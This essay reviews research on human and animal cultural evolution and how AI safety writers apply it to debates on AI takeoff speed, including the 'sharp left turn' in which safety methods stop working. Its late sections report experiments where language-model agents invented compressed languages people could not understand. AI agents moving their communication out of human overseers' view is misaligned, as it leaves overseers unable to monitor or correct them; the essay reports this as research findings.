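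Claudio Tennie used evidence from apes to support Heyes. He argued that apes imitate only after humans have trained or raised them, and that the ability fades when humans withdraw. His main example is Loulis, a ten-month-old chimpanzee whom researchers placed with four chimpanzees that had learned sign language from people. The researchers restricted their own signing around him for 63 months and reported that he came to use 51 signs. A later analysis of recordings found him using four, none of which he had clearly learned from the other chimpanzees. One animal is weak evidence, but the case suggests that apes can acquire some ability to imitate without being able to pass it on.

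Heyes and Whiten both think that copying exact body movements matters mainly for gestures, rituals and other social behaviour, and less for using tools. Laland's account requires people to pass on technology accurately, and if Heyes and Whiten are right, imitation cannot provide most of that accuracy. People would have to preserve techniques in other ways, for example through teaching and language, or by working out from a finished tool how to make another.

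### Mindreading, twins and genes

Heyes's best evidence on mindreading comes from Nicaragua. The first deaf people to learn the country's new sign language learned it when it had very few signs for mental states. People who learned it later, when it had more of these signs, were more likely to pass a test of whether they understood that someone can hold a false belief, even though they were ten years younger. If people came to understand minds mainly by introspection or by observing behaviour, the older group's extra years should have helped them.

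Conversation about minds appears to help children learn to read them, but it may not be essential. Rita McNamara and Tia Neha pointed out that in some societies custom discourages people from discussing what others think. Children there pass false-belief tests later than children elsewhere, but they do pass them. If mindreading were as much like reading as Heyes suggests, one would expect it to be missing where nobody teaches it. Heyes welcomed their evidence without answering this objection.

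Marco Del Giudice found an error in Heyes's use of twin studies. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in some ability, genes probably contribute to differences in it. Heyes had written that identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins in their ability to imitate. The study she cited had found that identical twins were more alike, with genes accounting for about 30 percent of the variation among two-year-olds. In another study, the figure was 45 percent. Heyes admitted the mistake and said her case rested on experiments. She added that genes might affect imitation indirectly, through attention or motivation.

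The correction matters less than it might seem because, as Del Giudice himself noted, twin studies measure the sources of differences between people. They cannot settle whether genes or culture produced an ability that nearly everyone has. Interest in chess and aptitude for it are 40 to 50 percent heritable, yet chess is a cultural invention. Conversely, an ability that evolved genetically could show no heritability if everyone had the same genes for it.

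Eva Jablonka, Simona Ginsburg and Daniel Dor made a broader objection. They think hominins had relied on socially learned skills for about two million years, so selection would have favoured brains that learned these skills with less effort, without making the skills rigid or automatic. The mouth, larynx and breathing muscles have adapted to speech, and the three see no reason why the brain systems that control them should have stayed the same. Heyes accepted the point about the body but argued that general abilities for learning sequences, along with correction from adults, could account for language. She also asked how anyone would know whether the proposed genetic change had happened.

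Heyes suggests that the cultural evolution of these ways of thinking took off about 250,000 years ago, when a changing climate altered human populations. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) estimated what kind of instruction people would have needed to pass on 103 Palaeolithic practices. They conclude that our ancestors could explain things openly to one another, perhaps with both gestures and words, at least 600,000 years ago. These estimates depend on modern judgements about how hard the ancient techniques were to learn. But if they are roughly right, genes had much longer to adapt to teaching and language than Heyes's date implies.

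Her account also has to explain why only humans developed these gadgets. Charles Rathkopf and Daniel Dennett noticed an apparent circularity in it. Heyes thinks accurate cultural inheritance depends on conscious rules about whom to copy, such as choosing the boat builder with the largest fleet, but she also thinks people learn these rules from their culture. The circularity disappears if cruder rules and less accurate inheritance came first and improved together, a possibility Heyes accepted. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, adds a cause specific to humans. Chimpanzees walk at three to five months and human infants at eight to twelve. A baby that cannot yet move around has to explore the world through its carers, so it learns early to treat other people as sources of help and information.

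Heyes and her critics disagree less than the words "gadget" and "instinct" suggest, since she told them that these are the ends of a continuum. Her account gives gene-culture coevolution a smaller role in explaining human uniqueness, because in her view genes did not need to adapt to each kind of cultural learning. That weakens one part of the cultural case, but she strengthens another by attributing to culture abilities that people usually count as individual intelligence.

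### What toddlers and apes have in common

A large comparison of children and apes is often used to argue that humans are not born with much greater general intelligence than apes. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tested physical reasoning, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and judging what had caused a noise. Others tested social skills, such as learning a solution from a demonstration, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

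The children and chimpanzees each succeeded on about 68 percent of the physical trials, and the orangutans on 59 percent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social trials, the children succeeded 74 percent of the time and the apes 33 to 36 percent. If humans already had a large general advantage in early childhood, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test.

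Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture. The results fit this view, but they also fit Heyes's, because the children had already spent two and a half years talking and playing with adults. The social tests may also have favoured the children. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that a human experimenter tested every participant, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species.

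The study also leaves adult reasoning untested. Kliesch notes that humans take twice as long as other apes to reach many developmental milestones, and self-control and related abilities continue to mature into adolescence. Genes could therefore give humans much stronger reasoning that appears only later, just as they cause the changes of puberty. Testing adults would not solve the problem, because by the time human brains are mature enough for a fair comparison, culture has already changed what people can do through years of language and schooling.

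### Can technology improve without understanding?

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested a narrower question, whether people need to understand a device to improve it. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Participants tried to make it descend as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the centre and on how they were balanced around it at the start.

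Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. In 14 chains people passed on only this information, while in another 14 they also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster.

The wheels became faster along the chains, but people's understanding did not improve. Passing on theories did not speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory tended to understand that factor better and the other one worse. They also tried a narrower range of arrangements.

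This supports Boyd and Henrich's claim that selection among variants can improve a tool beyond what its makers understand, but it does not show that reasoning contributed nothing. People might reason well enough to choose promising changes and still fail a test of general principles. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly treats the role of causal reasoning as an open question. The researchers also supplied the wheel, the movable weights, the goal and an exact measure of success, all of which a real inventor would have to come up with.

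François Osiurak and colleagues think that much of the improvement in technology comes from technical reasoning, their term for the ability to reason about the physical properties of tools and objects. In their partial replication of the wheel experiment, published in 2021, understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They argue that learners get ideas by reasoning about other people's designs. But people may have understood more because they had inherited better wheels to look at, so the correlation doesn't establish that understanding improved the wheels.

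Evidence from a real craft supports a view between the two positions. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood reported that Hadza men in Tanzania, who make and hunt with powerful bows, understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow's design but not others. This partial understanding could guide some improvements, while copying successful bows preserved the rest of the design.

The wheel experiment also tests only one kind of progress. Colagè and d'Errico distinguish between getting better at exploiting a natural phenomenon and learning to exploit an additional one. Moving weights on a wheel is the first kind. Going from a thrown spear to a bow, which stores energy in bent wood, is the second, and reasoning may matter more there because small adjustments to an existing design can't produce the new one.

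### Animal traditions that accumulate

The cultural account also claims that animals have little or no cumulative culture, and recent findings have made this harder to defend. In 2024 Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that they could open only by pushing one tab out of the way and then another, with no reward for the first push. No bee solved the box alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Yet a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

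Similarly, in the 2024 experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, chimpanzees learned to work a box from a trained companion. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) describes an older experiment that went further. Researchers taught chimpanzees a two-step way of getting food from a device that none had managed to open without help. The method spread through the group, then to a second group and a third.

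These animals learned something they had not discovered for themselves, as cumulative culture requires. The experiments provide less evidence about improvement over generations, because humans designed the solution and trained the first animal to perform it.

Bighorn sheep appear to accumulate knowledge without human teachers. In 2018 Brett Jesmer and colleagues compared established herds in the American West with sheep that wildlife managers had moved to unfamiliar land. Most sheep in the established herds migrated between seasonal pastures, while fewer than one in ten of the newly moved animals did. Herds got better at following the spring growth of plants over several decades, and it took about 40 years before most of a herd migrated. The likeliest explanation is that sheep learn routes from one another and add to what they learn. Their knowledge improves over generations, but it is limited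 to when and where to find grass.

Accurate copying is not confined to humans either. Whiten and Rutz cite a study that fitted simulations to recordings of house finches and estimated that the birds copied elements of their songs with more than 99.9 percent accuracy over 44 years. The finches meet the most important condition in Muthukrishna's simulations, but their copying has produced only songs, so fidelity cannot be sufficient.

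### Open-endedness

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from cases like these that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission explains why human culture is so powerful. They compared human culture with animal culture and with two other ways parents influence offspring without changing their DNA: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes are used, and parental effects, such as the influence of a mother's condition on her young. After considering seven other explanations for the power of human culture, they settled on the range of traits it can vary and pass on. They call this open-endedness, meaning that human culture can keep producing new kinds of trait without reaching a limit.

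Some of their examples of accumulation in animals are more persuasive than others. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time, which resembles human cultural change quite closely. It also describes how a young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, a practice so old that the farmed fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. But much of the accumulated change is in the fungus's genes, so a sceptic could reasonably decline to call it culture.

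Thomas Morgan traces open-endedness to the way people think about what they are doing. To make breakfast for his sons, for example, he has to fetch the equipment, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these subgoals has its own steps. He suggests that other animals may be unable to imagine such long sequences, or to set themselves subgoals at all. If so, their traditions can improve only until they reach the most complicated behaviour that one animal can keep in mind.

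Morgan's account partly returns the question to cognition, because what individuals can think limits how culture can evolve. A population of excellent copiers who could manage only two steps at a time would never build a kayak, however large the population. Culture would still be mainly responsible for finding good designs within those limits. Unlike Pinker's account, Morgan's requires people to be able to follow and rearrange a complicated procedure, but not to work out why it succeeds.

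The ability to think in subgoals might itself be partly cultural. In a commentary on Heyes, Peter Ford Dominey argued that language lets people combine elements, name the result and use it as an element in something larger. A cook who has the word "dough" can plan a pie without thinking through every step of mixing flour and water. If people learn to think in subgoals partly by learning to talk, then open-endedness might be another gadget, and Morgan and Feldman would be conceding less to inborn intelligence than they first appear to.

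Other researchers have taken up the idea but disagree about how much it changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that open-ended culture may require people to invent new goals and reason by analogy, as well as combine ideas. But it also says that the proposed animal cases typically lack sustained increases in complexity, which is close to the older view that Morgan and Feldman reject. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a tradition that improves for a while and then stops is cumulative under one definition but not another.

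The claim is also hard to test. Nobody can observe that a culture will never reach a limit, and animal traditions that seem to have stopped developing may be changing too slowly for researchers to notice. Human ancestors made stone handaxes for more than a million years with comparatively little change, and an observer during most of that time would have had good reason to think their culture had reached its limit too.

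## How AI safety writers use this work

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly more capable. Some writers on the dangers of advanced AI warn that if a modest change to an ape's brain made such a difference, a modest change to an AI system might do the same, perhaps too suddenly for anyone to respond. A takeoff is their term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability, and a fast takeoff is an abrupt one. The cultural account explains the human case differently, attributing part of the difference in capability to changes in the brain and much of it to accumulated know-how.

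Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, defended the inference in a 2021 written debate with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the environmental impact. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he reasoned, if humans gained so many abilities at once, a small addition to a chimpanzee's design must be enough to produce them. He wrote that somewhere in the space of possible designs, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". He expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until an AI crossed such a threshold and killed everyone.

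Yudkowsky does give culture a role. Selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and the same brains later built nuclear reactors. He says this took some new ways of thinking but no new brain, which is why it happened so quickly by evolutionary standards. He can therefore accept much of Henrich's history. He and his critics disagree about whether the threshold lay in an individual's ability to reason about anything or in a group's ability to keep what its members learn.

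### A jump that happens once

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate, used Henrich's account to argue against a fast takeoff. A species can go for a very long time without accumulating culture, and its abilities grow rapidly once it can accumulate a little, but accumulating slightly faster after that brings no comparable jump. In his view, early humans far surpassed other apes because the other apes did not accumulate culture. An AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would join a civilization that already does it, and would contribute in much the same way as a brilliant professor or an easily copied worker might.

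This argument works only if the AI is no more than slightly better. Henrich's research concerns how humans came to accumulate culture, and it sets no upper limit on how fast another system could do so. Another commenter, who also favoured Henrich's account, pointed out that the feedback between culture and brains was a huge discontinuity in evolutionary time. The commenter also relayed Henrich's speculation that this feedback began after our ancestors started living on the ground, which freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had left. Predators may then have forced them into larger groups, where they had more people to imitate, and pair bonds may have given slow-growing children more relatives to feed and teach them. If other species never started because they lacked circumstances like these, AI developers don't face the same obstacle, because they can supply the culture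 themselves.

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* argues that the sudden jump in human abilities gives no reason to expect one in AI. On its account, chimpanzees had little culture to learn from, so they had little to gain from becoming better at learning from others, and without that ability they built up no culture. Once humans escaped this circle, the ability and the culture grew together. Language models never faced this problem, because they could learn from the enormous body of human knowledge on the internet from the start. They have been under roughly constant pressure to make use of a roughly fixed stock of knowledge. The post acknowledges that the ability to use this knowledge could arrive abruptly, but describes this as unlikely because language models have improved steadily.

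A participant in a related discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If all that knowledge is already available, a new kind of AI that could use it better might skip centuries of cultural evolution. The availability of this knowledge removes one cause of a sudden jump, but it also increases the effect of any sudden improvement in an AI's ability to use it.

How much improving the reader matters depends on how one interprets the human evidence, and some writers claim more than their sources do. One commenter read Henrich as arguing that humans without culture are not much more intelligent than apes. Barnett agreed "75%", but added that individual humans are smarter than individual chimpanzees and that no culture could take ants to the Moon. Barnett's view is closer to the published work, since Boyd, Richerson and Henrich concede the same point about chimpanzees, and the runaway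 in Muthukrishna's simulations favoured animals that already learned well alone.

The post on the chimpanzee analogy also cites the finding that young children and chimpanzees do about equally well on physical problems. But the finding comes from Herrmann and colleagues, who tested two-year-olds, whose reasoning had years left to develop. The post's other example, feral children, is also weak evidence, because these children lacked ordinary care as well as culture.

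*Limits to Learning* makes the stronger claim that data fundamentally limit intelligence of any kind, and that nobody will explain Einstein by examining slices of his brain. Cultural evolution research doesn't support this. Other physicists could read the same journals as Einstein, so the journals cannot explain why his work differed from theirs.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's objection to the chimpanzee analogy does not depend on how much of human ability is cultural. In a February 2018 essay, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. Humans and chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because chimpanzees are the slightly worse version and did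 not transform the world.

His answer is that evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution could go a long time without making simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge, even if their group gains a great deal. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved rapidly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout, so they should find simple improvements as they go, which would make usefulness rise more smoothly.

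The barrier to observational learning in Boyd and Richerson's model is an example of Christiano's point. Evolution can't select for an ability because of benefits that appear only once the ability is common, but an AI developer can plan for those benefits.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI might differ from the human case, then treats smooth progress as the default without showing that AI design works that way. He argued that if a small change can produce very general abilities, developers might come across it suddenly too, whatever they were aiming for.

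Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, took a middle position. Ngo put 50 percent on there being simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 percent on humans continually pursuing all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo then considered why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimated how likely each explanation was to be the most important:

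| Explanation | Ngo's credence | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| These skills are of little use to animals with weaker general and social abilities | 40% | Gains could be abrupt once other abilities are good enough |
| Selection did not directly favour these skills | 45% | Fits Christiano's argument best |
| These skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | Gains could be abrupt once the prerequisites are in place |

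Ngo supported the 40 percent explanation with Lewis and Laland's result on copying accuracy, inferring that culture becomes abruptly more useful as other abilities reduce the error rate. But the result comes from a model, not from experiments, as Ngo claimed, and it does not imply a jump. Each halving of the error rate doubles a skill's expected life, so if the error rate halves at a steady pace, expected life doubles at the same pace. A jump would require accuracy to improve suddenly, or culture to begin accumulating only above some level of accuracy. Muthukrishna's simulations contain such a level, but populations can make up for poor copying by having more learners.

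Ngo's doubts about developers are better supported. AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early versions. Ngo also doubts that anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example. Developers don't design most of a modern AI system's abilities. They choose a training task, and an automatic process adjusts the system to do well on it. If they train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over, important abilities could emerge as side effects, much as they did in evolution.

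If a good idea has more effect when more computing power is available, an idea that researchers overlook at first will produce a larger jump when they discover it than it would have produced earlier. Ngo notes, however, that people can fill in for what an AI lacks. An animal has to do everything for itself, whereas an AI that is good at half of a job can be useful straight away, which would make its economic effects more gradual.

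Ngo's percentages are hard to turn into a forecast. One reader combined them to get an 85 percent chance that Christiano was wrong. Others thought that simple changes to chimpanzees, if they exist, would be evidence for a fast takeoff, not against it. Ngo clarified the question by imagining someone breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Christiano would expect their path to be much smoother than the human one, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be similar. Ngo still moved only a little towards very fast takeoff, because the argument covers only a few of the relevant considerations.

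### The bottleneck between generations

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives the most detailed cultural explanation of why the jump in human abilities was so large. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope argues that the human jump happened because evolution had preserved almost nothing of what animals learned.

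Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes carries over. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Pope supposes that culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, in which case culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The exact figure means little because an adjustment in a brain and a change in a gene pool are not equivalent units. But the comparison shows how a modest improvement in passing on knowledge could have a huge effect without a large improvement in the brain.

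Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers do not run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and keep only a tiny change to the starting design. They do train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses many times more computing power than its predecessor, so reusing all the earlier work would add relatively little. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn nothing from its record.

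Jan Kulveit objected that evolution had found ways around the bottleneck many times, since other animals also learn from their elders, but only humans' abilities grew so rapidly. He argued that there must have been some further threshold, which Pope had not explained. Pope replied that other animals' channels for passing on knowledge were full and gave each generation a fixed advantage, while human culture let the advantage keep growing. Kulveit doubted that the channels were full and thought it more likely that passing on more would not have benefited the animals on balance. He suggested that symbolic language might have worked like a modem, which let an existing telephone line carry far more. If so, the change was more like a software upgrade than an increase in data, and an AI system might gain from a similar upgrade.

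The animal evidence gives both Pope and Kulveit some support. Bighorn sheep improve their knowledge of migration routes over decades, but that knowledge never extends beyond finding grass, which resembles Pope's fixed advantage. Morgan and Feldman's idea of open-endedness favours Kulveit because it treats the kinds of traits a culture can pass on as more important than the amount. Kulveit is less convincing when he suggests that wild apes would probably keep a sign language if taught one. Researchers reported that the young chimpanzee Loulis came to use 51 signs while living with signing companions, but a later analysis of recordings found none that he had clearly learned from them.

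### Whether AI needs a culture of its own

Some participants in the 2021 discussion thought the human case settled little either way. One argued that the limits on how people accumulate knowledge are mostly biological, since people age, sleep, die, divide up their work and cannot copy themselves. On this view, a single AI system could do what took humans a civilization. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had made a related point about Henrich's account of brain evolution, in which humans need social learning because large brains are hard to sustain and lives are short. Shah argued that neither limit applies to AI in the same way, so developers might do better to concentrate on asocial learning. He later added that AI would still need social learning in practice, to use what humans already know.

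This is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a timetable for AI, but it doesn't follow that copying solves the problem of accumulating knowledge. In Henrich's equation for a population's skill, improvement comes from the spread in learners' results. If every learner copied exactly, the errors and the spread would both be zero, and skill would neither decline nor improve. Copies of an AI can work on different problems and pool the results, but they start with the same strengths and blind spots, and a collective brain benefits from members who think differently.

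Experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that accumulation needs particular conditions. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents. The agents built institutions, recorded norms and reused one another's artifacts when environmental pressure, cognitive limits on each agent and shareable objects reinforced one another. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Scale, intelligence and creativity were not enough by themselves, and the individual limits that AI is supposed to escape were helpful here.

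*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) likewise treats accumulation as something people still have to build. It proposes a shared store through which what one agent learns could help agents across different models, organizations and generations. It recommends that later agents understand, test and revise this knowledge instead of copying old records, and warns against records that only the model that wrote them can interpret.

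That warning has become more practical. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of AI agents treat a fictional alien. One agent could see the alien's symptoms and act on them, while the other had the treatment instructions. Every character they sent used up time, so they had a reason to be brief. The researchers ran the task 120 times with three leading models, for 15 rounds each time, and varied the time limit and whether the agents could discuss their performance between rounds.

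With a tight limit and these discussions, the agents developed compressed languages that people could not understand. The languages had a grammar, so agents could form and interpret combinations they had never used. Weaker models did not invent languages under the same conditions. But when the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer, even weaker models could learn an existing language from a record of earlier messages and actions. The newcomer never saw the discussions in which the original pair agreed on what words meant, but it could ask its partner about unclear terms.

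Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current language models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, which they say researchers had previously found only in humans. They leave out the disputed animal cases. Still, the weaker models acquired something they had failed to invent, much as the untrained bumblebees learned to open a box that no bee had solved alone. Accumulation would also require later newcomers to improve the language and pass on the improvements.

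In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) see a similar social process in much of current AI and argue that the intelligence explosion has already begun. They point to reasoning models whose internal deliberation resembles a debate, people who work in partnership with AI, and agents that copy themselves and collaborate. They think the important question is whether people will build suitable social institutions for these systems. Their account resembles Henrich and Muthukrishna's view of human inventiveness, but it does not imply a gradual takeoff, because a society of agents that can copy themselves could grow much faster than any human population.

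### AI and the stock of knowledge in late 2026

The argument that language models face a fixed stock of human knowledge was supposed to hold only until AI began to contribute significantly to that stock, and AI now does. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported a faster method for a central logic problem. The method refutes a widely used assumption that the problem takes exponential time. One of the company's internal models found the core algorithm with no human input. The result is now available to people and other AI systems, so AI is adding to the culture that later AI will learn from.

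This change weakens Pope's argument less, because the argument never assumed that the stock would stay fixed. Pope wrote that a fast takeoff could still happen if AI contributed to AI research or sought out new data that gave it useful skills. Pope expected progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI contributed more to the research than humans did, though less sharply than when humans began to accumulate culture.

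*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides some evidence about the first of these. It tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would amount to a sixteenfold increase in a year.

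The tasks cover only part of AI research, but progress on them has been very fast and, on that estimate, fairly regular. This fits Christiano's expectation better than a single leap would. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who argued in 2021 that some measure of progress can always look smooth in retrospect, even when the effects on the world arrive all at once.
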